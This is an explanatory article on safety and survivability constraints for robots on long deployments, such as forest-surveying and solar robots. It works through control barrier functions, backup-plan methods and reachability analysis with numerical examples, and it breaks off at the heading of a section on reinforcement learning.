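# Safety and survival constraints for autonomous agents on long deployments, and their cost in performance

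## Why long deployments change the design problem

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Owners increasingly leave agents such as Mars rovers, ocean gliders and crop-monitoring robots to work for weeks, months or years. Long-duration autonomy means operating without routine human help for longer than one battery charge, often while the machine and its surroundings change. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of a control method used throughout this field, also uses the one-charge threshold. *The STRANDS Project* (2016), which covers indoor service robots, uses "long-term" to mean at least several weeks of continuous running.

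The designer of such an agent must choose early whether to have it do a task as well as possible, or to first impose conditions (hurt nobody, keep enough charge to get back, stay intact) and let it pursue the task only within them. These conditions can reduce performance. For example, a robot that turns for home with a third of its battery left measures fewer trees that day. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how long the robot has to last and how much anyone knows about the place where it works.

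### Ten minutes and a year

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 missions in Finland, Switzerland and the UK with ANYmal, a battery-powered four-legged robot. The robot walks through a forest, scans the trunks with a laser and builds a list of trees and their diameters. The missions lasted between 4 and 21 minutes, and in three of them nobody had to intervene.

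That is a good result for a short trial, but it depended heavily on the trial being short. One charge lasts about 90 minutes, so the robot never had to recharge midway. A safety operator walked behind it with a remote control. When it sank to its body in a Finnish bog, the team ended the mission. If it had been alone on a year-long deployment, getting stuck there would probably have ended the deployment. The team also chose a plot in the Swiss forest with less undergrowth, because much of the forest was too overgrown in July for a robot 60 cm tall.

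These advantages disappear over a year-long deployment. The agent has to recharge itself hundreds of times, and sunlight is an unreliable supply under trees. The battery ages, so a reserve that was ample in June may be barely enough by February. The terrain also changes. Mattamala and colleagues surveyed a plot near Oxford in October 2023 but could not return to it the following June because undergrowth about a metre high blocked the way.

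In *ALFRED*, Johnson, Quail and colleagues (2026) report that their wheeled robot surveyed a forest corridor in Edinburgh from June 2025 to May 2026 and never missed a scheduled collection, despite a degrading battery. In August the cameras overheated because their printed housings blocked the airflow. Later a sensor mount broke, and the team replaced it the next day. People did all the repairs. An operator also steered the robot throughout, so that the campaign would not depend on mapping software handling seasonal changes. The 528 traversals produced only about 32 hours of recording over the year.

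Short trials are especially bad at revealing rare events. Suppose that in any ten-minute stretch the robot has one chance in a thousand of a fall from which it cannot get up. The chance of seeing at least one such fall is about 1.6 per cent over sixteen ten-minute missions, but about 89 per cent if the robot runs for an hour a day over a year.

### The terms, on one robot

In a long deployment, the robot might stay in the wood all year, with a charging dock at the edge. The robot and its software together are the agent. Its state is everything that affects what happens next, such as its position, its remaining charge and the softness of the ground ahead. An action is whatever it can command at a given moment, such as a walking speed and a turning rate. The controller computes those commands from measurements many times a second. A policy is any rule that maps states to actions, such as "go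 back to the dock below 30 per cent charge". The reward is the number the designer uses to score outcomes, such as one point per tree measured. Control engineers more often define a cost and minimise it. A model describes how actions change the state, for instance that walking forty metres uses one per cent of charge. A disturbance is an influence that the model omits or specifies only within limits, like a gust or a loose branch underfoot.

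A safety constraint prevents harm to people, property or the agent. For example, the forest robot stops when a walker comes near. A survivability constraint protects the agent's own ability to operate, for example by keeping enough charge to reach the dock. A robot can satisfy the first kind and violate the second if its battery runs flat in deep shade, where it harms nobody but can't move again.

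Survivability also requires that a robot can still avoid failure, not just that it hasn't failed yet. Magnus Egerstedt, a control theorist and dean of engineering at the University of California, Irvine, illustrated this on the UCI Podcast with the example of a car that has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The forest robot is in the same position if it is 500 metres from the dock and has only enough charge to travel 400.

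A plan is optimal if it achieves the best possible value of a stated objective under a stated model. For this robot, the optimal plan might be the route that measures the most trees per charge, given a map and an estimate of energy use. With a different map or estimate, another route may be best.

People often confuse robustness with adaptability, but the two call for different engineering. Robustness means keeping acceptable behaviour under disturbances or model errors without changing the controller. For example, a robust robot stays upright on wet leaves with the gait it used on dry ones. Adaptability means restoring acceptable behaviour after conditions change by changing the model, controller or plan. For example, an adaptable robot that finds its path overgrown marks it closed and plans another. Mattamala and colleagues saw some of both. Their laser-based position estimates kept working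 in tall undergrowth. For walking there, the engineers adapted the system themselves by switching to a controller that ignores the visible terrain, because it coped better with dense growth.

Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, make a similar distinction for teams of robots. They use "robustness" only for withstanding bounded disturbances without changing structure, and "resilience" for handling shocks that nobody modelled, often by adapting or reorganising. Designers build in robustness beforehand, with margins based on a guess about what may happen. Adaptation happens after the surprise, so the robot has to survive long enough to respond.

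Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, consider learning on site important for long deployments in changing places. Such learning can also be hazardous, because a robot that revises its own model could make the same sort of mistake that Johnson and colleagues found in theirs. When started with the software description of a different build of itself, their robot would run but behave incorrectly, which could be dangerous.

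### Survival first

Egerstedt argues in *Constraint-Based Control Design for Long Duration Autonomy* that when robots have to work over long time scales, optimality should "take a backseat" to survivability. Keeping the robots from breaking or running out of energy matters more than having them do a given task as effectively as possible.

On the podcast, he gives the example of a self-driving car told to reach a stop sign in the least time. The optimal plan is to accelerate at full power and brake at the last second, so a small error leaves the car in the middle of the intersection. Notomista and Egerstedt (2018), in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, explain more generally that optimal policies depend on precise model assumptions, which a long deployment will probably violate. In the forest, if only trees count toward the objective, any charge left at the dock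 is wasted, so the best route under the model tends to bring the robot home with its battery nearly empty. If the model understates energy use by five per cent, the robot stops short of the dock.

Hardware designers face the same trade-off. Johnson and colleagues chose the repairable design over the optimal one when the two conflicted. For example, they gave their robot two separate power supplies so that either could be repaired without touching the other, although this made the robot heavier and somewhat less efficient.

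Egerstedt began to develop this position on a family trip to Costa Rica, where he wondered how sloths could survive when they are so slow and easy to prey on. He concluded that slowness has advantages, chiefly in energy. Jonathan Pauli, an ecologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who advised the project, made the same point in the World Economic Forum's *Meet the ‘Slothbot’, that's monitoring the environment very, very slowly* (2019), saying that an animal that lives slowly can persist in a small area for a long time on very little energy. This thinking led to SlothBot, a solar-powered robot that moves slowly along wires, and to a research programme set out in the paper *Robot ecology* (2018) and Egerstedt's book *Robot Ecology* (2021). Nguyen, Rodriguez Curras and colleagues, including Egerstedt and Pauli, continue the programme in *Mutualisms as a framework for multi-robot collaboration*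 (2025), which applies ecological ideas to teamwork between robots.

The central loan from ecology is that an organism's habitat constrains, and so shapes, what it does. Egerstedt treats the richness of an animal's behaviour as a function of those constraints. Notomista and Egerstedt took the thought literally and asked whether constraints alone could drive a robot. Their robots have instructions to "do nothing, subject to task and survivability constraints":

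$$\min_{u}\ \|u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_{\text{surv}}(x,u)\ge 0, \quad c_{\text{task}}(x,u)\ge 0$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $\|u\|^2$ a measure of effort. Each $c$ is a function that stays non-negative as long as the action meets one requirement, either survival or enough progress on the task. When neither constraint requires action, the solution is $u=0$ and the robot stays still. It moves when the battery runs low or the work falls behind. Notomista and Egerstedt make survival a hard constraint, which the robot may never relax, and the task a soft one, which it may relax with a penalty. They express the survival condition using control barrier functions.

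The ecological analogy is suggestive but weak as an argument, because sloths evolved their way of life through the deaths of a great many animals that lived differently. A designer with one robot can't rely on that process and has to write down the constraints before deployment.

One reply to this whole position is that an objective that counted every future loss would already reward survival. A robot lost after the second of twelve monthly surveys misses the other ten. If the objective sums all twelve, the best policy will keep charge in reserve without a separate rule. On this view, the car at the stop sign has a badly written objective that counts seconds but omits the crash.

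Notomista and Egerstedt note that, in practice, methods that weigh the task against an energy reserve in a single objective need careful tuning, or the robots trade survival for short-term reward. Both sides want the robot to survive, but they disagree about whether a designer can specify the possible losses and their probabilities well enough to trust an objective that adds them up.

### When nobody can list the conditions

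Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, call a setting structured if people can fully characterise its long-term nature in advance, and unstructured otherwise. They observe that for a fully modelled robot in a completely known, unchanging place, long-term autonomy reduces to robustness. For this reason, they leave out of their survey most factory and warehouse robots, which run for years largely because people built their surroundings to be known.

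A storeroom with a complete map is therefore structured even if it is cluttered, while an open stretch of bog is unstructured. Mattamala and colleagues encountered bog-holes and thickets that they judged impossible to detect in advance with laser or camera.

Unstructured surroundings weaken the case for optimal planning, but they also limit what any fixed list of survival rules can do. An optimal plan requires a list of possible events and their probabilities, and in an unstructured place that list is incomplete. A survivability constraint requires less information. Spare charge, for example, helps against a detour, a headwind or a cold battery, so the designer doesn't have to predict which one will occur. The designer still has to estimate at least how much energy the trip home will take, and spare charge doesn't protect against other kinds of hazard. Johnson and colleagues required their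 robot to tolerate rain, gusts, mud, dust, pollen, humidity and the site's full range of temperatures, but the cameras still overheated inside housings the team had printed. Prorok and colleagues write that engineers can design for constraints they know beforehand, and that the hard part is discovering new ones.

### What the evidence can establish

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases no one will test. Notomista and Egerstedt rely on a theorem that a robot starting inside a safe region never leaves it if the controller always satisfies a certain inequality. The guarantee is only as good as the equations of motion, which don't account for terrain such as bogs.

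Johnson and colleagues calculated from geometric models that the usable share of their robot arm's reachable poses rose from 34.0 to 66.1 per cent over three builds. They warned that the models, which omit cable routing and small fasteners, are slightly optimistic.

Simulation is the cleanest way to measure how much a constraint reduces performance, because it can replay the same year with and without the constraint. In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (2019), a simulated explorer with no energy limit matched the desired pattern of coverage more closely than one that had to keep its battery charged. The difference is the performance lost to staying charged under that model, which includes only the hazards that somebody programmed.

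Physical trials include friction, sensor noise and other effects that nobody modelled. They tend to be few and short, with people present, and some are partly simulated. In *Long-Duration Robot Autonomy* (Notomista, 2020), six real wheeled robots covered an area for longer than one battery life, but the batteries were simulated.

Only deployments expose a machine to wear, seasons and rare events together, but they usually involve one robot, with people helping and no comparison machine. Johnson and colleagues report that no structural part of their frame failed in two years. They take this to show that the frame was sufficient for the work, but not to prove that it was durable. Their robot also missed none of its 29 field days. Even if those days counted as independent tests, that result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of failure of up to about 10 per cent a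 day.

Loss records show how robots are lost, including from causes that no designer listed. Calculating a loss rate also requires a count of the surviving robots and their operating hours. The records are not enough to determine whether a different controller would have saved a lost robot. They also omit the opposite failure, in which a robot spends the whole year in its dock.

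## Proofs that an agent stays within safe limits: control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach the point of breaking a constraint, such as keeping enough charge to return to its dock. The closer the robot is to that point, the more slowly it may approach it. The robot applies this limit at each step instead of checking every future that could follow for a flat battery, which no onboard computer can do many times a second.

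### The barrier condition

The designer first writes a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the constraints hold and negative when they don't. For the forest robot, $h$ could be its battery charge minus the charge it needs to walk home. The safe set is all states where $h(x)\ge 0$, and its boundary is where $h(x)=0$. The designer wants to prove that this set is forward invariant, which means that a robot that starts in it never leaves.

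*Control Barrier Functions* traces the mathematics to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s, that a set is invariant exactly when $h$ never decreases at the boundary. This condition is hard to build into a controller because it doesn't restrict the robot until the robot reaches the boundary, when it may be moving too fast to stop. Some later methods required that $h$ never decrease anywhere in the set. That is too strict for a battery, because a robot that may never reduce its spare charge can't leave the dock.

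The modern condition lets $h$ fall, but limits the rate:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, and the simplest choice is a constant times $h$. The inequality allows $h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all at the boundary, where the right-hand side is zero. The requirement at the boundary is again Nagumo's condition.

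Forward invariance follows from comparing $h$ with a quantity that starts at the same value and decays at exactly the permitted rate. In the linear case, $dh/dt\ge-\alpha h$, this quantity is $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Whenever the two are equal, $h$ falls no faster than this quantity, so it can't drop below it, and $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}\ge 0$ for as long as the condition holds.

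Most of the theory assumes equations of motion of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ describes what happens without any action and $g(x)u$ is the effect of the action $u$. The chain rule gives $dh/dt=\nabla h\cdot f+\nabla h\cdot g\,u$, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in $u$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one available action satisfies that inequality. The main theorem is that any controller that always picks such an action keeps the robot in the safe set, provided its commands vary smoothly enough with the state and the slope of $h$ isn't zero on the boundary.

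The converse also holds for closed and bounded sets. If any controller can keep the robot inside such a set, then $h$ meets the condition there for some choice of $\alpha$. So in principle, the method doesn't rule out any such set that a robot could have stayed in.

It remains to choose among the permitted actions. A designer usually already has a nominal controller, meaning one that pursues the task before any constraint applies. The safety filter takes its proposed action $u_{\text{nom}}$ and finds the nearest permitted one:

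$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot f+\nabla h\cdot g\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h)$$

This is a quadratic program, a squared objective with linear constraints, which small computers can solve in a few milliseconds or less. With a single constraint and no limit on the actions, the answer has an explicit formula. If the proposed action already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction that brings $dh/dt$ up to the minimum the inequality allows. The same filter works whether the proposed action comes from a route planner, a human operator or a learned policy.

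### A robot on a line

Suppose the forest robot moves along a straight track with its charger at position 0. It uses 1 per cent of its battery a minute whether it moves or not, its top speed is 10 metres a minute, and the designer wants it to dock with at least 10 per cent left. With $E$ for the charge, $k$ for the drain and $v$ for the top speed, the barrier function is the charge left over after the trip home and the reserve:

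$$h=E-10-\frac{k|x|}{v}$$

At 200 metres the trip home takes 20 minutes and 20 per cent of the battery, so the robot must turn back when its charge falls to 30 per cent. If $u$ is its outward speed, then $dh/dt=-1-u/10$. $h$ falls by one point a minute when the robot stands still and by two when it walks outward at full speed. It stays constant when the robot walks home at full speed, because the charge needed to get home falls as fast as the charge remaining.

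Now suppose the robot is at 200 metres with 40 per cent left, so $h=10$. With $\alpha=0.1$ per minute, $h$ may fall by at most one point a minute. The condition becomes $u\le 0$, so the robot may stand still or turn back but not go further out. With $\alpha=0.2$, which also satisfies the theorem, $h$ may fall by two points a minute, and the robot may continue outward at full speed.

The stricter setting shortens the robot's range. If the robot leaves the dock fully charged and the nominal controller always commands full speed outward, the stricter setting starts to slow it at 350 metres and turns it round at about 381. The looser setting starts to slow it at 400 metres and turns it round at about 415. A robot that turned at the last possible moment would reach 450 metres. The stricter setting doesn't noticeably increase the charge left at the dock. As long as the nominal controller keeps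 commanding outward motion, the filter lets the robot return slowly, and under both settings it docks with barely more than 10 per cent. A designer who wants more charge at the dock has to raise the reserve itself.

At $h=0$ the robot can only go home at top speed. *Control Barrier Functions* counts it as a practical advantage that the condition also works from outside the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes $h$ below zero, the condition requires $h$ to rise again. This robot can't make $h$ rise, because it would have to walk home faster than its top speed of 10 metres a minute. At best it can hold $h$ constant and dock with slightly less than the reserve.

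### Making the task a constraint as well

The "do nothing" formulation from the previous section needs no nominal controller, because the task is itself a constraint. Notomista and Egerstedt describe the task by a function $J(x)$ that is zero when the task is done and positive otherwise, such as the robots' total distance from their target positions, and use $-J$ as the barrier function. Because $-J$ is negative until the task is done, the barrier condition makes it increase towards zero, just as it would bring a robot back into a safe set.

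Survival and the task can conflict, so the task constraint contains a slack variable $\delta$, the amount by which the robot may fall short on the task:

$$\min_{u,\delta}\ \|u\|^2+\kappa\,\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh_{\text{surv}}}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h_{\text{surv}}),\qquad -\frac{dJ}{dt}\ge-\alpha(-J)-\delta$$

The survival constraint is a hard constraint because it has no slack. (Notomista and Egerstedt print the survival constraints in their combined program without the minus sign that their definition requires.) *Control Barrier Functions* adds a weight $\kappa$ that sets the penalty for falling short on the task.

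Suppose the task constraint requires the robot on the line to move outward at 5 metres a minute towards the next tree, with a permitted shortfall of $\delta$, so that $u\ge 5-\delta$. With a full battery and $\kappa=1$, the optimal solution is to walk at 2.5 metres a minute, which leaves a shortfall of 2.5. With $\kappa=9$, the robot walks at 4.5. At 200 metres and 30 per cent charge, the survival constraint forces $u=-10$, so $\delta$ rises to 15 to satisfy the task constraint, whatever the value of $\kappa$.

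The previous section described the complaint that objectives mixing task and energy need careful tuning. The constraint-driven form also needs tuning, since a low $\kappa$ makes the robot put little effort into its task even when the battery is full. But a badly chosen $\kappa$ only affects how well the robot does its job, and doesn't prevent it from returning to recharge.

The drawback is short-sightedness. The program finds actions that reduce $J$ at the current instant, and Notomista and Egerstedt prove only that the robots reach a stationary point of $J$, where no small move helps. That point may be better than its neighbours but still a poor solution.

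### When actions affect the barrier only indirectly

In the line example, the action was the robot's speed, which appeared directly in $dh/dt$. Often the action doesn't appear there. Suppose a heavier robot is rolling towards a ditch, and the controller commands its acceleration. If $h$ is the distance to the ditch, $dh/dt$ is minus the robot's speed, which no command can change instantly. The commanded acceleration appears only in the second derivative of $h$.

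The remedy is to build a second barrier function from the first. The first condition is $dh/dt\ge-p_1h$, where $p_1$ is a positive constant. In this example, it limits the robot's speed to $p_1$ times the distance left. With $p_1=0.2$ per second, a robot 5 metres from the ditch may move towards it at no more than 1 metre a second. The designer then treats the margin in that condition as a new barrier function, $h_2=dh/dt+p_1h$, and applies the barrier condition to $h_2$. Acceleration appears in $dh_2/dt$, so the filter can enforce this second condition. Keeping $h_2$ non-negative keeps the speed within the limit, which keeps the robot out of the ditch. Quantities three or more derivatives away from the action need further barrier functions, built in the same way.

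The theorem applies only if the robot starts inside the set at every level. Like Egerstedt's car that hasn't crashed yet, a robot 5 metres from the ditch and moving at 2 metres a second hasn't fallen in, but it is already outside the second-level set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its safety.

*Persistification of Robotic Tasks* uses such a stack to keep a solar-powered robot working indefinitely, and calls the process of modifying a task in this way "persistification". The robot moves through a field of light that varies with place and time. Above a threshold brightness its battery charges, and below it the battery drains. Notomista and Egerstedt deliberately model the drain as if the motors always drew maximum power. The real battery then lasts longer than the modelled one, which leaves a margin for things nobody modelled. It also removes the robot's action from the energy equation.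 The barrier function keeps the charge between a minimum and a maximum:

$$h_1=(E_{\max}-E)(E-E_{\min}),\qquad \frac{dh_1}{dt}=(E_{\max}+E_{\min}-2E)\,\frac{dE}{dt}$$

The action does not appear in $dh_1/dt$, because $dE/dt$ depends only on the charge and on the light where the robot is standing. Moving changes the light, so the action appears in the next derivative. Notomista and Egerstedt define $h_2=dh_1/dt+\gamma_1h_1$, require $dh_2/dt\ge-\gamma_2h_2$, and add a term for the movement of the sun. If an action satisfying the last inequality always exists, $h_2$ stays non-negative, so $h_1$ does too, and the battery never runs down.

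The guarantee depends on the condition "always exists", which can fail where the light is uniform. A small move in any direction there leaves the charging rate unchanged, so the action drops out of the inequality, which then gives the robot no direction to go in. The paper models separate charging stations as isolated bumps in the light field, which is flat between them, so a robot far from every station could have this problem. The barrier function for the line avoids this because it includes the distance home.

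Energy limits alone would also let the robot leave the charger as soon as its battery rose above the minimum. The paper therefore adds a soft constraint that drives the battery towards full charge, and gives this constraint more weight once charging has begun. The robot then works until its battery is low and charges until it is full, which also reduces wear on the battery.

Another difficulty arises when the inequality depends directly but not linearly on the action. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) models power as rising with the square of speed, so an inequality on energy use is not linear in the speed command. Integral barrier functions, which Notomista includes in the persistification framework of his thesis, treat the command as part of the state. The controller then chooses how fast to change the command,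 and the inequality is linear in that rate.

### A headwind, and barriers that allow for error

The robot in the earlier example turned back 200 metres from the dock with 30 per cent of its battery left. If a headwind halves its return speed to 5 metres a minute, its 30 minutes of charge, including the reserve, will carry it only 150 metres, and it will stop 50 metres short of the dock.

The theorem is still correct, because it covers only robots that move at the speed the controller commands. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) deals with the same weakness in an indoor testbed, the Robotarium at Georgia Tech. Outside users upload programs to run on its small wheeled robots, and barrier functions stop the robots from colliding. Wheel slip and lost data packets could still make the robots violate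 the constraint, and after a collision a person had to mark the experiment for a rerun.

Their fix is to replace the single predicted motion with a set of possible ones. The robot's velocity is $f(x)+g(x)u$ plus some disturbance from a known set, and the barrier condition must hold for the worst disturbance in it. That seems to require infinitely many checks. But $dh/dt$ is linear in the disturbance, so the worst case always lies at a corner of the set, and checking the corners $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_p$ is enough:

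$$\nabla h\cdot f+\nabla h\cdot g\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h)-\min_i\ \nabla h\cdot\psi_i$$

For the robot on the line, the corners are no wind and a wind that pushes it outward at 5 metres a minute. At $h=0$ the robust condition requires a homeward command of 15 metres a minute, which the robot can't deliver. The old $h$ is therefore not a valid barrier in this wind, and the robust theory doesn't supply a replacement. The designer has to write a new one based on a return speed of 5 metres a minute, which makes the robot turn back at 200 metres with 50 per cent left.

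The new rule keeps the robot safe in wind but reduces its range on calmer days. In still air, it limits the robot to 300 metres instead of 450, and the robot returns to the dock from that distance with 40 per cent of its battery unused.

Learning the disturbance can recover some of that range. In *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) fit Gaussian processes to the difference between the robot's measured motion and the motion the model predicts. This statistical method gives an estimate and an uncertainty at each place, and it works with few data points. The robots visit the places where the uncertainty is greatest, and the disturbance set shrinks as measurements come in. If data showed that the wind on the line never exceeded 2 metres a minute, the robot could plan on a return speed of 8 metres a minute and go out to 400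 metres.

Their 2021 paper also covers errors that multiply the command, such as a worn wheel that turns less than the controller orders. Handling these errors directly for a two-wheeled robot would require 64 inequalities at every step, but they show that four are enough.

The learned set weakens the proof, however, because errors can fall outside it. The designer chooses its width as a number of standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, two standard deviations give 95.5 per cent confidence, so about one error in 22 falls outside the set. A single brief excursion rarely matters, but errors on a real robot tend to persist, and a headwind may stay outside the set for the whole trip home.

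The estimation method also assumes that the disturbance doesn't change over time. Emam and his co-authors say that the barrier theorems extend easily to changing disturbances, but they leave estimating those disturbances to future work. This is a large gap for a year-long deployment. Motor wear and weather, which they list among their reasons for the work, both change over time, and a wind map learned in June could be badly wrong by February.

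### Committing only to plans with a way home

The line example also assumes that the robot can walk straight back. In a wood it may have to go round a thicket, which it won't know about in advance if the wood is unmapped. Fouad and colleagues therefore measure the energy needed to get home along an actual path. A planner builds a map as the robot explores and regularly produces a route back to the charger. Their method smooths the route and moves a reference point along it towards the charger as the spare energy runs down, and the robot follows that point. The method works with any planner, but the proof assumes that obstacles stay where they are, so it wouldn't cover the plot near Oxford, where summer growth closed the way in.

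A family of methods from the University of Michigan checks whole plans instead of using the barrier inequality. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic one, called gatekeeper. At each planning step, the software takes the next stretch of the mission planner's preferred route and adds a backup route ending somewhere the robot can remain safely. It then simulates the combined plan. If the whole plan stays within the robot's current estimate of the safe region, the robot commits to it. If not, the robot keeps following the last plan it committed to, which also ends somewhere safe.

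Suppose the robot on the line is at 200 metres with 32 per cent of its charge left, and plans a minute at a time. The first candidate plan is to go outward for one more minute and then return. The robot would turn at 210 metres with 31 per cent, use 21 on the way back and dock with exactly 10, so the software accepts the plan. A minute later, the candidate is to continue to 220 metres, where the robot would have 30 per cent but need 32 to return and dock with 10. The software rejects that plan, so the robot follows the previous one and turns round.

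Safety follows by induction, because the robot starts with a safe plan and only ever replaces it with another safe plan. The method is attractive for machines with complicated dynamics because it doesn't require finding a function that satisfies an inequality at every state. The guarantee still depends on the robot correctly identifying the safe region, and on the backup destination being usable on arrival, so it would fail if the destination were a charger with a tripped fuse.

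The energy version, eware, uses the charging station as the backup destination. A further version, meSch, lets several robots share one station. If two would arrive too close together, it brings one home early, which loses some working time. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a moving station whose position the robots know only roughly. Each robot also carries its own fail-safe planner, so that it can return if the central computer fails. The proofs assume the worst rate of battery drain, and also that the mobile charger never needs charging. The intended charger is a ground vehicle whose battery lasts several hours, so the second assumption is reasonable for an afternoon of flying but not for a deployment of weeks.

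The same method can limit the use of resources other than energy. A robot that navigates by camera accumulates position error as it travels and reduces it near known landmarks, so Naveed and colleagues treat the error as a budget that the robot can renew at landmarks.

Barrier functions and backup plans are closely related. *Control Barrier Functions* describes how to build a barrier from an evasive manoeuvre. The designer follows the manoeuvre forward from each state and sets $h$ to the smallest safety margin along the way. The barrier for the robot on the line is an example, with "walk home at top speed" as the manoeuvre. Because the manoeuvre uses only actions that the robot can perform, the filter always has at least one permitted action inside the safe set.

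### The largest set that can be kept safe

If the evasive manoeuvre isn't the best available, the safe set is smaller than it needs to be, and the robot gives up work it could have done safely. For the robot on the line, the best manoeuvre is to walk straight home at top speed, so the set is as large as it can be. The best manoeuvre is much harder to identify for a machine that can brake, swerve or do both.

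Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It works backwards from the states that break a constraint and finds every state from which no available actions can avoid them. If the designer includes disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst case. All other states are safe, provided that the robot acts correctly. The calculation includes actuator limits from the start.

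*Control Barrier Functions* describes a control barrier function used on a self-balancing Segway that must not lean more than 15 degrees. A barrier based on the lean angle alone would have ignored the motors' 15-volt limit, so the engineers computed the safe set on a grid of forward speed, lean angle and rate of lean, with 75 values of each.

That makes 421,875 grid points, which is manageable, but each extra state variable multiplies the number by 75. The five-variable car model in the same overview would need about 2.4 billion points, and a standard twelve-variable drone model would need more than $10^{22}$. A long deployment would also require variables for battery charge and temperature, which would increase the number further.

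The Segway engineers also had to fit a polynomial to the grid, because the filter needs a smooth formula. The filter then keeps the machine inside the fitted set, but the proof doesn't cover any part of that set that lies outside the computed one. One can instead search for a polynomial barrier from the start, using algebraic conditions that a computer can verify. This avoids the grid but may find a safe set smaller than the largest possible one.

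### Where the guarantee gives out

The basic filter does not include the limits on a real machine's actions. The robot on the line has a valid action at $h=0$ only because the formula uses its true top speed. If wear reduces that speed to 9.5 metres a minute, no action satisfies the condition at the boundary, and the solver reports that the optimization problem has no solution. The outcome then depends on whether anyone programmed a fallback state, such as stopped, docked or landed.

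Constraints that can each be satisfied alone may also be impossible to satisfy together. *Control Barrier Functions* combines energy limits and collision avoidance by taking the smallest of the separate barrier functions, which is non-negative only when all of them are. This describes the safe set, but it doesn't guarantee that any action satisfies every constraint at once. Suppose the robot has just enough charge to get home and a fallen trunk lies across the track. The energy constraint requires it to drive home at full speed, while the collision constraint requires it to stop. In the 2021 paper on learned disturbances, Emam and his co-authors state that they assume a solution exists. Anyone applying the theorem to a new robot has to prove that one exists or build in a fallback.

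Deadlock is a less obvious failure, because every constraint holds and the solver finds an answer at every step, but that answer is to stand still. This can happen when the nominal controller commands motion straight toward an obstacle and the filter cancels it. The filter computes its answer for one instant at a time, so it can't find a detour that requires moving sideways for ten seconds. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* acknowledges a similar limitation in its own instant-by-instant method, which prevents robots from planning their charging. A path planner above the filter usually helps, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee progress.

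Errors in the model use up part of the reserve, and a fixed reserve protects less the further the robot is from the dock. If an ageing battery drains at 1.5 per cent a minute, a robot that turns back at 200 metres with 30 per cent charge reaches the dock just as its battery runs out, but one that turns back at 400 metres with 50 per cent stops about 67 metres short. A reserve proportional to the length of the return trip would protect equally at both distances.

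The barrier condition also depends on the robot's true state, but the controller has only measurements of it. If the battery gauge reads five points high, the robot turns five points too late. Naveed and colleagues describe controllers that include a bound on the estimation error in the barrier condition. With a five-point bound, the controller uses the lowest charge consistent with the gauge reading, so the robot turns at 200 metres when the gauge shows 35 per cent. Someone still has to know the right bound, which can change as the gauge drifts.

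No margin protects against a hazard that the state doesn't include. The barrier for the robot on the line depends only on position and charge, so $h$ can stay well above zero while the robot sinks into a bog or its cameras overheat.

Some of these failures are easier to find than others. Engineers can search for impossible combinations of constraints before deployment, because these follow from the mathematics of the program. They can find model errors and bad gauges by comparing predictions with measurements. Missing hazards are the worst, because the calculations contain no sign of them. They are probably the main reason to discount a proof for long deployments in unstructured places.

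### Ranking people, the machine and the task

When constraints conflict, at least one has to be relaxed, and it is better to decide which in advance than to leave the choice to the solver. Notomista and Egerstedt rank survival above the task, but they treat collision avoidance and energy as equally hard constraints, which works as long as the two never conflict.

The robot's survival constraint can conflict with the safety of people nearby. Suppose the robot is 200 metres out with 30 per cent of its battery, and a family has stopped for a picnic on a narrow stretch of the track. To get home before its battery runs out, the robot would have to drive through them at full speed. It should wait instead, even if the battery runs flat, because its owner can collect it. The natural order of priority for this machine is people first, then the robot, then the trees.

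In the program, the constraint protecting people therefore has no slack, the survival constraint has slack with a very high penalty, and the task has slack with a low one. Penalties alone give only an approximate ranking. Suppose survival requires a speed of 10 metres a minute homeward, the task requires 5 outward, and a shortfall on survival is penalized a hundred times as heavily as one on the task. Leaving effort aside, the total penalty is lowest when the agent goes home at 9.85 metres a minute. The shortfall on survival is small, but it grows with the speed the task requires. To enforce a strict ranking, the controller solves the problem in stages. It first finds the actions that protect people, then keeps those that do least damage to survival, and only then considers the task. This takes more computation and can make the commands jump when a constraint switches on, which matters because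 the invariance theorem assumes smooth commands.

The rule for people also needs careful wording. Given an assumption about how fast people move and how far away it can detect them, a robot can guarantee that it will be standing still by the time anyone reaches it. It can't guarantee that it stays two metres from a child, because the child can run at it.

Constraints should be ranked by what they protect on a particular machine, not by name, because standing still is not a safe fallback for every machine. A drone that runs out of energy over a crowded path falls on it, so keeping enough charge to reach a landing place protects people and belongs at the top. The same reserve on a wheeled robot mostly protects the owner's investment. The task can also move up the order. In search and rescue, a standard example of long-duration work, a robot carrying a radio to an injured walker should probably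 spend the last 10 per cent of its charge getting there, but it would turn back if its designer had hard-coded survival above the task.

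## Learning under constraints: what reinforcement learning can guarantee

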